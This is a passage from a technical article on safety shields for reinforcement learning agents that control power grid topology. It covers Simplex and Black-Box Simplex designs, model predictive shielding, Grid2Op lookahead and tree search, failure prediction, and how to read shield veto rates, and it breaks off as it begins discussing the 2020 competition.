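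Late action is not better in general, because a controller that chooses well can safely act earlier. At a threshold of 0.95, a greedy agent that simulated every action on its list completed all the episodes, while the PPO agents completed 78.6%. A simulation check might have stopped many of the harmful early actions, but the experiment did not test that. The researchers expect performance to fall at thresholds above 1, where lines may disconnect before the agent acts.

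The agents did much worse when an opponent disconnected lines during the episodes, and none completed an episode at any threshold. The PPO agents that lasted longest were those trained against the opponent and tested at the highest threshold, 0.99. They survived 7.0% of the steps on average, or about two days out of 28. The greedy agent survived 9.0% and the do-nothing agent 1.9%.

A threshold of 0.99 also conflicts with the N-1 rule. In the earlier example of three parallel lines at 80% of their limits, the loss of one line starts a cascade. An agent with this threshold would do nothing until the line had failed. Waiting carries no penalty in an episode without outages, so the 92.6% is weak evidence of how early an agent should act on a real grid.

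### What the proof would need on a transmission grid

The main obstacle to using Simplex for topology control is that nobody has a verified baseline. The experiment shows that doing nothing does not qualify. The greedy agent completed every episode without an opponent but failed to complete any with one, so its good record is not a guarantee. Expert rules and curated lists of actions also lack guarantees.

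Without a verified baseline, the set of recoverable states is unknown, so the decision module cannot evaluate the second part of the forward switching condition. It can evaluate only the first part, which is whether the action leads to an unsafe state before the next decision. A one-step simulation check is roughly equivalent to this first part.

A one-step check can miss trouble that builds up slowly. Suppose 130 MW is crossing the triangle of three buses, which loads line 1–3 to ρ = 0.91. Demand at bus 3 will grow by 8 MW per step over the next hour, and the generators can shift only 5 MW per step. Even if they start now, the transfer will grow by 3 MW per step and exceed the line's limit of 142.5 MW at the fifth step. With redispatch as the only fallback, this state is safe but unrecoverable, and a one-step check would accept it.

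Doing nothing can be a sound baseline where the system recovers by itself. Phan and colleagues' other main example is an artificial pancreas, whose baseline controller just switches off the insulin pump. Stopping the insulin is enough unless the patient's blood sugar is already on course to fall too low, which the decision module can check by simulation. On a power grid, whether doing nothing is enough depends on future demand and weather, which are not part of the present state.

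The Taylor method also requires h to change smoothly, but opening a breaker changes the flows instantly. The extended version of the microgrid study covers systems that switch between several modes, such as a battery that charges and discharges. But each layout of a transmission grid would be a separate mode, and the 14-substation grid has about 390 billion layouts, excluding mirror-image duplicates, according to the centrally coordinated study.

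Outages can also violate the proof's assumption that the decision module can bound everything that might happen within one period. A lightning strike can push a grid from a recoverable state to an unrecoverable one whichever controller is in charge. To account for such events, the module would have to treat the loss of any line as a possible outcome of every action. A strict N-1 test does part of this, but as the earlier sections showed, it can reject every available action on a stressed grid.

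The learned agent can also limit what the fallback can do. After the agent regroups a substation, the cooldown prevents any other controller from changing that substation for several steps. A fallback proved safe with all its actions available might not be safe when one is blocked, so the proof would have to include the cooldown counters in the state. The proof also requires the grid to start in a recoverable state. It may no longer be in one when the learned agent takes over, because the activation threshold often delays that until a line is already near its limit.

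Dividing the grid among several agents, each with its own shield, would not remove these problems. In *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems*, Phan, Yang and colleagues (2017) show that controllers that switch separately can fail to protect the whole system. Their example is a rover with one software component that chooses destinations and another that steers. When the battery runs low, the first component switches to its baseline controller, which sends the rover back to a charging station. The trip is certain to stay within the energy budget only if the steering also switches to its baseline, so the two must switch together. Regional grid agents would need similar coordination, since a handover in one region can change the power flows in the next.

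The requirement for a verified baseline may be the easiest of these to relax. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) proves that checks during operation can replace proving in advance that the baseline is safe.

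## Checking that a way out remains several steps ahead

Every action in a sequence can pass a one-step check, and the grid can still reach a state where every available action fails. The contest's cooldowns and reconnection waits make such states more likely, especially while demand is rising.

### A dead end in the triangle

Suppose a generator at bus 1 and a wind farm at bus 2 supply the customers at bus 3. The limits are as before, 95 MW on line 1–3 and 80 MW on the other two lines. At 18:00 the forecast for 18:05 is 90 MW from the generator and 76 MW from the wind farm. With every line in service, line 2–3 would carry 80.7 MW (ρ = 1.01), so do-nothing fails the check. Two other actions pass:

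- Opening line 1–2 gives each source its own line to the customers. The highest ρ is 0.95, and the action is free.
- Moving 5 MW of generation from bus 1 to bus 3 brings the highest ρ to 0.99, and it costs money.

An agent that checks one step ahead and chooses the action with the lowest loading will open the line. The wind then drops, and the generator at bus 1 has to make up the difference. In the table, the agent that opened the line also shifts 5 MW to bus 3 at every later step, which is the most the generators can shift in one step. The agent that moved 5 MW at the start takes no further action.

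| Time | Bus 1 before redispatch | Wind at bus 2 | Highest ρ after opening line 1–2 | Highest ρ after moving 5 MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18:05 | 90 MW | 76 MW | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| 18:10 | 102 MW | 66 MW | 1.02 | 0.95 |
| 18:15 | 108 MW | 62 MW | 1.03 | 0.95 |
| 18:20 | 111 MW | 61 MW | 1.01 | 0.96 |

At 18:05 the first agent has no action left that would keep ρ at or below 1. Closing line 1–2 again would bring the highest ρ down to 0.975, but the line is in cooldown until 18:20. If protection allows two steps of overload, line 1–3 trips at 18:20 and the generator at bus 1 loses its last connection to the customers. If protection had disconnected line 1–2, the agent would have had to wait longer, 12 steps, before closing it again.

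Something similar seems to have happened in the 2021 contest. *Learning to run a power network with trust* describes a January evening on which the greedy runner-up made a long series of changes, moved far from the reference topology and then failed. The winner, which planned up to four actions ahead, got through the same evening with four changes. This is one case, and the two agents differed in other ways.

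### Keeping a proven way out in store

Black-Box Simplex, the design by Mehmood and colleagues that needs no advance proof for the baseline controller, accepts a proposed action only together with a complete plan for what to do afterwards. The decision module always holds one plan that it has already checked, and each step goes like this:

1. The learned agent proposes an action.
2. The baseline controller builds a candidate sequence that starts with this action and continues with its own commands.
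3. The decision module simulates the whole sequence. If the sequence is permanently safe, it replaces the stored one. Otherwise the stored sequence stays.
4. The module carries out the first command of the stored sequence and deletes it. If only one command is left, the module keeps it and repeats it.

A sequence of commands is permanently safe if the system stays within its limits while the sequence runs and while the last command repeats forever afterwards.

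The safety proof is a short induction. If the stored sequence is permanently safe from the present state, so is the sequence the module uses next, because the module replaces the stored sequence only with another permanently safe one. After the first command, the remaining commands are permanently safe from the new state, so the same argument applies at the next step. A system that starts with a permanently safe sequence in store therefore never leaves its limits. Neither controller has to be correct, and both can be neural networks.

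The decision module must never accept an unsafe sequence, and it needs an accurate model of the system with bounds on any disturbance. For a system without randomness, one simulation of the sequence is enough. With uncertain measurements or disturbances, the module has to calculate every state the system might reach. If that takes too long, the module abandons the calculation and uses the stored sequence, so a slow check reduces performance but not safety.

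In one test, Mehmood and colleagues used neural networks derived from a collision-avoidance system for pairs of aircraft to steer three simulated F-16s towards a common point. On their own, the networks let two aircraft pass within 175 feet of each other, well inside the 500 feet that counts as a near collision. With Black-Box Simplex and a required distance of 1,500 feet, the closest approach was 1,602 feet. In a run with 15 aircraft, the closest approach was 1,500.5 feet, which suggests that the module intervened only as much as it had to.

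In the triangle, the module would have rejected opening the line at 18:00. The best continuation is to shift 5 MW at every step and close the line at 18:20, but in simulation this still causes an overload at 18:10. The module would have carried out the stored plan instead, for example moving 5 MW and then doing nothing.

A grid check can show that a plan stays safe until the end of the forecast, but not permanently. The aircraft end their plan flying straight and level and moving apart, so they can keep repeating the last command without colliding. A grid has no such safe end state, because demand and weather change every few minutes. With a 12-step forecast, each rejection uses up one step of the stored plan, and after 12 rejections in a row no proven steps remain.

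### Model predictive shielding

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, 2019) describes a closely related method, which simulates one step of the learned policy and then up to N steps of a backup policy. If the backup policy stays within the limits until it reaches a region known to be permanently safe, the shield allows the learned policy's action. Otherwise the backup policy acts. The induction is the same as for Black-Box Simplex, except that the shield stores no plan and relies on the backup policy to produce the same commands again.

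The backup has two parts. A recovery policy drives the system towards an equilibrium, such as a robot standing still, and a simple feedback controller keeps it there. Only the feedback controller needs a proof. The recovery policy can come from reinforcement learning, because the simulation tests it each time.

Bastani tested the method on a cart that has to move right while balancing a pole. The learned policy had trained on runs of 200 steps and was almost never safe when runs lasted 1,000. With the shield, it was always safe. A version with N = 0, which had to stay in the region of proven safety, was also safe but hardly moved.

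A larger N therefore gives the learned policy more freedom, because the backup has more time to reach the safe region. In a typical grid check, looking further ahead gives the policy less freedom. The check does not include a safe region to reach and requires the grid to survive every simulated step, so the action can be rejected at each extra step.

Bastani's proof assumes that the simulation predicts the future exactly. Li and Bastani (2019), in *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics*, drop that assumption. They simulate the backup many times with random disturbances, draw a box around the states the backup reaches at each step, and require the planned path to stay far enough inside the limits that the box fits too. The guarantee then holds only with some probability, so the risk of failure grows with repeated use. If the backup takes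 over 50 times in a week and fails once in 1,000 uses, the chance of at least one failure is about 5%. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) gives the same kind of guarantee for a model the program has learned from data.

### Looking several steps ahead in Grid2Op

Grid2Op lets an agent test a plan in two ways. obs.simulate returns an observation with its own simulate function, so the agent can chain calls to test a sequence of actions. The agent can also request a forecast environment, a complete copy of the simulator loaded with the available forecasts, and step through it as if it were the real grid.

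The simplest plan in Grid2Op's planning guide is to simulate taking an action and then doing nothing until the grid fails or the forecast ends. The agent picks the action that keeps the grid running for the most steps. Doing nothing serves as the stored way out, so if the grid survives the whole forecast, at least one safe continuation exists. The test can reject a good action, because a better continuation may exist when doing nothing fails.

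Counting only the steps before a blackout would be too lenient, because an overloaded line stays in service for a few steps. A stricter check also requires ρ to stay at or below 1. In the triangle, this check accepts the 5 MW shift but rejects opening the line, because ρ would be 1.07 at 18:10 if the agent then did nothing.

Testing ten actions over 12 steps takes 120 power flows, or about 1.3 seconds at 11 milliseconds each. Testing every sequence is infeasible because a list of 208 actions gives nearly 1.9 billion sequences of four.

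### Tree search

Monte Carlo tree search deals with this by exploring only the promising sequences. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, combines this search with a neural network that suggests moves. Dorfer, Fuxjäger and colleagues adapted the method to the 118-substation grid in *Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero* (2022) and won the 2022 contest.

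The search starts from the present state and repeatedly follows a path of simulated actions until it adds a new state to the tree. At each branch it takes the action with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

Here Q is the average result so far of action a in state s, P is the probability the neural network assigns to that action, and N is the number of earlier visits. The constant c sets how much the search favours actions it has rarely tried.

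Dorfer and colleagues made three changes for power grids:

- The tree contains only critical states, where a line is above 98% of its limit. The program runs through the quiet steps in between without branching, so a short path in the tree can cover many hours.
- The search ends early once it has found enough actions that are each followed by a long quiet period.
- The agent chooses the action that leads to the longest survival anywhere in the tree. AlphaZero normally takes the action it has visited most often.

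Several agents were tested on 520 simulated weeks, with an opponent that disconnected power lines. The topology agents chose from 2,000 of the grid's 72,958 possible topology actions.

| Agent | Steps survived | Average time per step |
|---|---|---|
| Do-nothing | 19.2% | 9 ms |
| Simulate all 2,000 actions one step ahead | 61.1% | 153 ms |
| Simulate the network's top 25 one step ahead | 65.3% | 34 ms |
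| Full tree search, with the future known | 76.9% | 1,714 ms |
| Redispatch and curtailment only | 74.5% | 31 ms |
| Network's top 5 combined with redispatch | 82.1% | 53 ms |

The 76.9% is an upper bound, because the search used the real future of each week. Searching with perfect foresight added 11.6 percentage points to the 65.3% scored by the one-step agent with the same network. That 65.3% already includes part of the benefit of planning, since the network was trained on tree searches. This would explain how 25 simulations could beat the exhaustive search's 2,000. The network tends to favor actions that work out well later, while the exhaustive search picks whichever action looks best five minutes ahead.

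Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (2026), in *Learning to Run Power Networks*, studied the same kind of agent on the 14-substation grid, in four-week episodes. Their best version survived 98.4% of the steps, compared with 91.8% for a strong PPO agent. Its reward was 1 for each step the grid survived and 0 for a failure or an illegal action. More elaborate rewards did worse, probably because they discouraged actions that temporarily raise the loading but keep the grid running. Search without guidance from the neural network did almost as well as guided search and needed less training.

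### Why looking further ahead is worth less

Forecasts get less accurate the further ahead they look because each step adds new errors. If these errors are independent and equally large, the typical total error grows with the square root of the number of steps. For example, if the forecast flow on line 1–3 has a standard error of 2 MW after one step, the standard error after 12 steps is about 6.9 MW.

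For 95% confidence, a check then needs a margin of 3.3 MW at one step ahead and 11.4 MW at 12 steps. On a line with a limit of 95 MW, the highest acceptable forecast loading falls from 0.97 of the limit at one step to 0.88 at 12. The margin stops the check from passing some plans that would fail, but it also makes the check reject some that would have worked.

In the triangle example, a small forecast error is enough for the check to miss the dead end. At 18:00, a two-step check rejects the line opening only if the forecast includes the drop in wind. If the forecast for 18:10 has 72 MW of wind instead of 66, the generator at bus 1 has to supply only 96 MW. A 5 MW shift then brings ρ to 0.96, and the check accepts the opening.

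*Toward Adaptive Grid Resilience* (2026) measured the effect on a related task, reconnecting customers on a small local grid over six hours. The researchers trained agents that received forecasts of renewable output one, two, four or six hours ahead, and varied the forecast error. They also tested model predictive control, which plans by optimisation and treats the forecast as correct. The scores are rewards, so higher is better.

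| Forecast error | Agent, 1 hour ahead | Agent, 2 hours ahead | Agent, 6 hours ahead | Model predictive control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 18.18 | 18.95 | 18.94 | 19.98 |
| 10% | 16.63 | 18.29 | 15.81 | 17.28 |
| 25% | 16.70 | 16.64 | 14.07 | 12.86 |

The planner performed best with perfect forecasts. At 25% forecast error, it lost 36% of its reward, while the agent with a one-hour view lost 8%. The figures are noisy (the one-hour agent did better at 15% error than at 10%), but the six-hour view clearly lost its value.

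Multi-step results from Grid2Op depend on how the designer sets up the forecasts. According to Grid2Op's *Time Series Handlers*, the forecasts in its multi-step example are perfect unless the user adds noise. The noise option multiplies each true value by a random factor whose spread depends on how far ahead the forecast is. Another approach is to plan for several possible futures at once. *S3TS (2026)*, a tree-search method for energy planning, builds on scenario trees, in which each branch is one possible future.

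Prediction errors in later steps matter less than these figures suggest if the agent replans every five minutes, because it carries out only the first action of each plan. Predictions for the later steps only need to be accurate enough to show whether that first action would leave a way out.

### How agents fail

In *Fault Detection for Agents on Power Grid Topology Optimization*, Lehna, Hassouna and colleagues (2024) studied failures by running three agents on the 118-substation grid, each on 1,662 weekly scenarios with ten random seeds. The first agent did nothing. The second used a neural network and a few rules, and acted when a line reached 95% of its limit. The third extended the second by also looking for better overall layouts when line loads were between 85% and 95% of the limit. The agents failed in 99%, 70% and 69% of their runs, respectively, for a total of 39,635 failures.

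For each failure, the researchers compared the grid one step before the end with the grid at the start of the week. They then used a clustering algorithm to sort the failures into five types:

| Type of failure | Do-nothing | Network and rules | Extended agent | All failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many substations changed | 10% | 61% | 58% | 39% |
| Lines disconnected | 56% | 12% | 12% | 30% |
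| Lower demand | 26% | 19% | 22% | 23% |
| Higher flows on lines | 7% | 7% | 7% | 7% |
| Much higher generation | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

The two active agents mostly failed after changing many substations. In failures of this type, the highest line loading one step before the end averaged only 1.03, so a check based on line loading would have given little warning. These failures fit the idea of a dead end but don't prove it, because agents that survive longer also have more time to change substations, and this type had the longest median survival, 496 steps.

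Looking ahead could not have prevented every failure. In 4,057 cases, about a tenth of the total, the opponent disconnected one particular line and the neighbouring lines failed in a cascade within three steps. The researchers consider failure certain once this line is lost, because the agents could not reduce demand.

### Predicting failure as an early trigger

Lehna and colleagues also trained models to recognise a coming failure from the state of the grid. Half of their 189,563 examples came from heavily loaded grids that were not about to fail. The rest were split equally among grids one, three and five steps before a failure. The best model, a set of decision trees built with the program LightGBM, classified 82% of cases correctly across the four classes. It distinguished failure from survival in 87% of cases, and did equally well on scenarios from the contest's separate validation set.

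The warning is weaker early on, when it would be most useful. Five steps before a failure, the model's average predicted probability of survival was still 38%. Its most important inputs were mostly counts of how long particular lines had been overloaded, and these counts are still zero if the grid has reached a dead end but no line has overloaded yet.

The researchers suggest using such predictions, instead of a fixed loading threshold, to decide when an agent should act. A shield could also use them to start the fallback early, but false alarms would be common. Half the examples in the test data were failures, whereas almost none would be on a working grid. If a week has 200 heavily loaded steps, the last five of which lead to a blackout, and the model correctly classifies 87% of both the dangerous and the safe steps, it will flag about four of the five dangerous steps and about 25 of the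 195 safe ones. Roughly six in seven alarms will be false.

Whether a false alarm is acceptable depends on what it triggers. If it starts a deeper search, it takes a second or two of computing. If it starts redispatch, it costs money, and if it calls an operator, it uses up attention that may be needed later. A sensible design would use a low alarm threshold for the search and a higher one for redispatch and operator calls.

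The alarm must also come early enough for the fallback to work. If redispatch is limited to 5 MW per step, a warning five steps ahead allows 25 MW, but one step ahead allows only 5 MW. In the triangle, an alarm at 18:05 would be too late, even though the blackout is still three steps away, because keeping line 1–3 within its limit at 18:10 takes a shift of 7 MW and only 5 MW is possible by then.

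## How often the fallback takes over

Anyone who runs a shield needs to know how often it intervenes, because whether false alarms are tolerable depends on how many there are. Published counts are hard to compare because some papers report vetoes per episode and others report the share of decisions vetoed, and episodes last from 17 hours to four weeks.

### What to count and what to divide by

Suppose an agent runs a grid for one contest week of 2,016 steps. Line loadings pass the activation threshold in only 100 of those steps, so the agent makes 100 proposals, and the shield vetoes 20 of them. The shield therefore intervenes 20 times per episode, in about 1% of steps and on 20% of proposals. The 20% describes the agent best, because the agent had no chance to make a mistake in the other 1,916 steps, but the 1% is more useful to operators who want to know how often the fallback will run.

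Vetoes per episode are easy to misread because a blackout ends the count. An agent that gets 10 vetoes and blacks out the grid after one day (288 steps) has 3.5 times as many vetoes per step as one that gets 20 in a full week, even though its total is lower.

If the fallback keeps control for a while, the share of time it is in control matters as well as how often it takes over. In the microgrid tests, the baseline controller stayed in control for an average of 7 to 19 control periods after each switch. On a transmission grid, one veto can have a longer effect, because if the fallback splits a substation, the new layout stays until another action changes it.

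Each expert rule's activation rate should be calculated from only the cases in which that rule could act. The reconnection rule, for example, can act only when a line is out of service and its waiting time is over. Ten reconnections could mean that the rule acted in all ten such cases or in only ten of a thousand.

*Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency* (2026) gives a formal definition of the intervention rate. In slightly simplified notation, it is

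IR = E_{x∼d} [ 1(π(x) ∉ C(x)) ]

Here π(x) is the action the agent proposes in state x, and C(x) is the set of actions the shield allows there. 1(…) equals 1 if the proposal is outside that set and 0 otherwise. The average is over d, the distribution of states that the system visits with the shield in place. Changing the fallback changes which states the system visits, so it can change the rate even if the agent and the check stay the same.

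*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) measured the intervention rate on a simulated drone as the share of steps per episode in which the shield altered the action. Shields that replaced an unsafe action with a randomly chosen safe one intervened much less often than shields that moved it to the nearest safe action. The nearest safe action is usually on the edge of the safe set, which tends to leave few safe options at the next step. Agents penalized for each correction during training had the lowest intervention rates.

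The same paper also tested shields that remove unsafe actions before the agent chooses. These shields never have to overrule the agent, so the paper instead reports the average size of the set of safe actions, relative to its size at the drone's target position. The paper also calls this an intervention rate, but it is not comparable with the other rates.

### Malik's veto counts

Malik combined the one-step check described earlier with two kinds of learned agent, both trained on the 14-substation grid. The flat agent chooses grid actions directly. In the hierarchical agent, a high-level neural network proposes topology goals and a lower layer carries them out. Both agents propose an action at every step, so the rate per step equals the rate per proposal. Episodes stop after 200 steps, or just under 17 hours.

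One test forced a line outage on the 14-substation grid. Another ran the agents on a larger grid that they had not trained on. This grid has 59 lines, the same number as the 36-substation grid, although the paper also describes it as having 118 buses. In the table, peak ρ is the highest line loading in each episode, averaged over the episodes.

| Test | Controller | Steps survived | Peak ρ | Vetoes per episode | Vetoes per 100 steps |
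|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line outage | Flat, no shield | 50 | 1.21 | – | – |
| Line outage | Flat with shield | 158 | 1.14 | 23.6 | 14.9 |
| Line outage | Hierarchical with shield | 200 | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Larger grid | Flat, no shield | 200 | 0.88 | – | – |
| Larger grid | Shield only | 200 | 0.91 | 18.8 | 9.4 |
| Larger grid | Hierarchical, no shield | 200 | 0.98 | – | – |
| Larger grid | Hierarchical with shield | 200 | 0.87 | 12.4 | 6.2 |

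The paper reports 0.0 vetoes for the agents without a shield because no check examined their proposals. The table above leaves those cells empty so that the zeros aren't mistaken for a perfect record.

After the outage, the shield rejected about one in seven of the flat agent's proposals and one in 800 of the hierarchical agent's. The flat agent had 94 times as many rejections per episode but about 120 times as many per proposal, because its episodes were shorter. The hierarchical agent's rate is based on only five rejections in 4,000 steps (an average of 0.25 per episode over 20 episodes). If rejections occur independently, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one in 340 steps to one in 2,500.

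In a further test on an unfamiliar grid, the hierarchical agent with its shield averaged 190.2 steps and 0.1 vetoes per episode over 20 episodes, or two vetoes in total. The average length shows that at least one episode ended early. If a grid failure ended it, the shield's check probably missed the actions or events that led to the failure.

### Whether the shield enforced a hard limit

In the outage test, the grid's safety depended heavily on which agent was behind the shield. With the flat agent, peak loading averaged 1.14, so at least one episode went well over the limit, and some episodes ended before step 200. With the hierarchical agent, the peak averaged 0.85. These results contradict Malik's description of safety in this design as an invariant that the shield enforces during operation, "independent of policy quality or training distribution".

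One reason may be that losing a line can overload other lines before the agent proposes an action for the shield to test.

The fallback may explain why the overloads lasted. The paper describes two versions. In the main text, the shield uses a limit of 1.0 and searches for the safe action that differs from the proposed one by the fewest control changes. The version in the appendix uses a limit of 0.98 and replaces the rejected action with do-nothing, but does not require do-nothing to pass the check. The appendix also restricts the agents to doing nothing or disconnecting a single line.

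When 150 MW crosses the three-bus triangle, every action on the appendix's list fails, because doing nothing leaves line 1–3 overloaded and opening any line makes the overload worse. The shield would reject every proposal and do nothing until line 1–3 tripped. If the agent proposed doing nothing, the shield would record a veto and then do nothing anyway, so some of the 23.6 vetoes per episode may have changed nothing. The search in the main text would not help either, because it chooses only among safe actions and there are none.

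In a test without forced outages, random actions screened by the shield kept the 14-substation grid running for only 102 of 200 steps, even though peak loading averaged 0.96. This points to another gap, since the appendix lists no action that reconnects a line. Each disconnection can pass the loading test, but the line then stays open, and the grid probably ends up with too few lines to keep running.

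Malik did not test an agent that does nothing, but van der Sar and colleagues did, on the same 14-substation grid. Without an opponent, it survived an average of 20.9% of a four-week episode, or about 1,700 steps. Malik's episodes last only 200 steps, so an agent that proposed do-nothing almost every time would probably survive most of them and receive very few vetoes. The hierarchical agent's low veto rate could therefore mean that it had learned either to choose well or to stay passive. The paper's metrics do not include the share of do-nothing proposals, which would show which it was.

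In tests by van der Sar and colleagues, a do-nothing agent facing an opponent lasted about 155 steps, close to the average of 158 for Malik's shielded flat agent. The figures are not directly comparable, because the opponent attacked repeatedly and Malik's average cannot exceed 200. It is therefore unclear whether the shielded flat agent did any better than leaving the grid alone.

### Vetoes on a grid that stayed up anyway

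Every controller survived all 200 steps on the larger grid, including both agents without a shield, so the shield's vetoes cannot have improved survival in that test. They may have increased the safety margin, since peak loading was 0.98 for the hierarchical agent alone and 0.87 with the shield.

The "shield only" row is harder to interpret because the paper describes this controller as the flat agent in one place and as random actions in another. Without a shield, the flat agent's peak loading averaged 0.88, so a check with a limit of 0.98 or 1.0 should rarely have rejected its proposals. The row reports 18.8 rejections per episode, which fits random actions better. If the controller did act randomly, the check rejected the hierarchical agent's proposals about two thirds as often as random ones, which is weak evidence of skill.

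The numbers are also noisy. Malik reports results for the combined system on this grid in two tables. Survival and peak loading are the same in both, but vetoes per episode are 10.0 in one and 12.4 in the other. At the paper's default of five episodes per result, these would be 50 and 62 vetoes in total.

On the small grid, Malik also tried a filter based on control barrier functions, which are closely related to the barrier certificates used for the microgrid. The paper describes this filter as stricter than the ordinary shield, so it would normally reject more actions, but it recorded no vetoes in 20 episodes, compared with five for the shield. The difference could be due to chance, or the filter may correct actions without logging the corrections as vetoes.

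### How often the expert rules fire

van der Sar and colleagues counted how often three expert rules acted while PPO agents trained on the 14-substation grid. Each rule acted only if a simulation showed that it would improve on the agent's current action. The trained agents survived about 7,000 steps per episode without an opponent. With one, they survived about 460, judging by the later tests. Dividing by those lengths gives the last two columns:

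| Rule | Per episode, no opponent | Per episode, opponent | Steps between firings, no opponent | Steps between firings, opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnect a line | under 0.005 | 3–4 | over 1.4 million | 115–155 |
| Open an overloaded line | under 0.005 | about 0.01 | over 1.4 million | about 46,000 |
| Return to reference topology | 2–4 | 0.2–0.4 | 1,750–3,500 | 1,150–2,300 |

When the agents faced an opponent, they returned to the reference topology at least as often per step as they did without one. They did so only a tenth as often per episode because the episodes were much shorter.

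For reconnection, the difference is real, and it is larger per step than in the counts. The rule fired roughly 10,000 times as often per step with the opponent, because it had far more lines to reconnect. Without an opponent, a line went out of service only if an overload tripped it, since the grid has no planned maintenance and the agents could regroup substations but not switch lines. Overload trips were more common early in training, when the two line-switching rules fired up to 0.05 times per episode, ten times the later maximum.

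How often a rule fires is a poor guide to its importance. The reconnection rule fires only three or four times per episode, but agents trained against the opponent survived less than half as long without it. At most load levels, the grid returns to the reference topology only once in several days, but each return changes the layout for every step that follows.

The revert threshold, the loading below which the rule may return the grid to its reference topology, also affects how often the rule fires. Without an opponent, the rule fired about twice per episode at a threshold of 0.8 and three to four times at 0.9 or 0.95. Comparisons between agents have to hold such settings constant.

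### Batteries and voltage control

The best field data come from *Real-world validation of safe reinforcement learning*, which tested four controllers for 12 days each in four houses with batteries and electric-car chargers. The controllers chose new set-points every 15 minutes, and the safety layer checked them every five seconds. Across the four houses, each controller made 4,608 decisions and went through nearly 829,440 checks. One bad set-point could activate the safety layer up to 180 times, so the share of checks that activate it can differ widely from the share of decisions it corrects.

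The controller that triggered the safety layer most often had fixed rules and no learned agent. It used the battery whenever the house needed power, so the battery was often empty by the time the car was charging, and the safety layer then had to reduce the car's charging power. The experiment required a full battery at the end of each test day, and charging it together with the car could also exceed the limit on the grid connection.

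The reinforcement learning agent had fewer activations than the fixed rules but drew more energy above the connection's limit, at 593.9 watt-hours compared with 408.4. A planner that used model predictive control drew 295.5 watt-hours above the limit. A controller based on decision trees drew only 27.1 and had by far the fewest activations. Its main trouble came in one half-hour of heavy household demand, which produced 360 activations from two decisions if the layer was active throughout.

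A count of activations also ignores how large each correction is. Reducing a charger from 7.4 kW to 7.3 kW counts the same as switching it off. For controllers with continuous outputs, the size of the correction can be more informative. *Distributionally Robust Safety Filter for Learning-Based Control in Active Distribution Systems* (2023) uses this measure for voltage control on local grids. The agent's reward includes a penalty for the difference between the reactive power it requests from solar inverters and the amount the filter allows. During training on a 33-bus test grid, the filtered agent caused no voltage violations, while two unfiltered agents caused many.

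An intervention rate averaged over the whole day can hide when a safety layer is needed. In *SAVER* (2021), a reinforcement learning agent had to keep a local grid between 11.4 and 12.6 kV. Without a safety layer, more than half of the grid's nodes were above the upper limit at noon; adding the layer kept voltages in range. Such a layer may have to correct almost every action at midday even if it is idle all night.

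### What a high or low rate can mean

*Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency* treats a high intervention rate as a sign that the agent and the shield are poorly matched. Malik adds that a low rate shows the agent has learned to behave safely. Both readings are plausible, but the rate alone cannot establish either.

Suppose a share u of an agent's proposals is unsafe. The check catches a share c of the unsafe proposals and wrongly rejects a share f of the safe ones. The veto rate is then

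u · c + (1 − u) · f

A veto rate of 5% could come from an agent that makes one unsafe proposal in 20 and a check that makes no mistakes. It could also come from an agent that makes one unsafe proposal in 10 and a check that misses half of them, which is dangerous. Or the agent might make no unsafe proposals while the check rejects one safe proposal in 20, which is only inefficient.

Other data can separate the possible explanations:

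| Rate | Possible explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Low | The agent chooses well | It stays within limits when the shield only records vetoes and does not act |
| Low | The check is too lax | Overloads follow actions that passed |
| Low | The test is easy | Random actions also receive few vetoes |
| Low | The agent is passive | Most of its proposals are do-nothing |
| High | The agent chooses badly | The rejected actions cause overloads in a copy of the simulation |
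| High | The check is too strict | The rejected actions prove harmless in the copy |
| High | The grid is in trouble | Do-nothing and the alternatives fail too |
| High | One mistake repeats | Vetoes come in runs, with the same proposal each time |

Most of this evidence is easy to collect in Grid2Op. For each veto, the program can log the state, the proposed action, the simulated loading, the replacement action and the result. It can also copy the grid at the moment of a veto and run the rejected action in the copy to see what happens.

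*Synthesizing Efficient and Permissive Programmatic Runtime Shields for Neural Policies* (2024) draws the same distinction between necessary interventions, without which a violation would have happened, and unnecessary ones. The study compared two methods of building shields on eight control systems, none of them a power grid, over 1,000 runs of 5,000 steps each. Shields built with one method intervened an average of 313 times, and those built with the other 473 times. Much of the difference came from the shields, so a high count does not necessarily mean that the agent performed badly.

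That study also found that an intervention can cause new violations later, because it changes the states the system goes on to reach. A log of vetoes may therefore include some that the shield itself caused. Suppose a shield blocks a regrouping and takes no action instead, and demand then rises until every later proposal fails. The log will contain a long series of vetoes, although allowing the first action might have prevented all of them.

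Recording which part of the check failed also helps. *Learning Multi-Timescale Interventions under Safety and Resource Constraints* (2025) does this for simulated insulin dosing, where one test follows the trend in blood sugar and another limits the insulin still active in the body. The paper uses the type of activation to diagnose the agent and does not count the activation itself as a failure. A grid shield could keep separate counts for overloads, power flows that do not converge, islands and illegal actions. Those counts would have shown that the illegal regroupings Hassouna and colleagues found came from how the program wrote its actions, not from poor outputs by the neural network.

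The most direct way to test whether an agent still needs its safety layer is to remove the layer in simulation. Eichelbeck and colleagues did this with an agent that controlled two household batteries. The layer kept enough charge in them to supply the house for an hour if the grid connection failed. Over 50 simulated days with the full layer, the charge never fell below this reserve by more than a rounding error. When the researchers removed the part that protected the reserve, the same agent let the charge fall as much as 0.40 kWh below the safe level. An agent trained without that protection, with only a penalty for breaking the rule, fell short by up to 0.67 kWh. Training with the protection reduced the largest shortfall, but the agent still needed it to maintain the reserve.

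## How much of the performance comes from the check and the rules

Switching off a shield in simulation shows how much the agent depends on it. The reverse experiment removes the neural network but keeps the simulator and the rules. If the score barely falls, the network was adding little.

### The 2020 competition

The Learning to Run a Power Network contests allowed agents with no learned part, so they provide a rough version of this experiment. Because all of the top ten teams in 2020 simulated actions before taking them, their scores mostly compare ways of deciding which actions to simulate:

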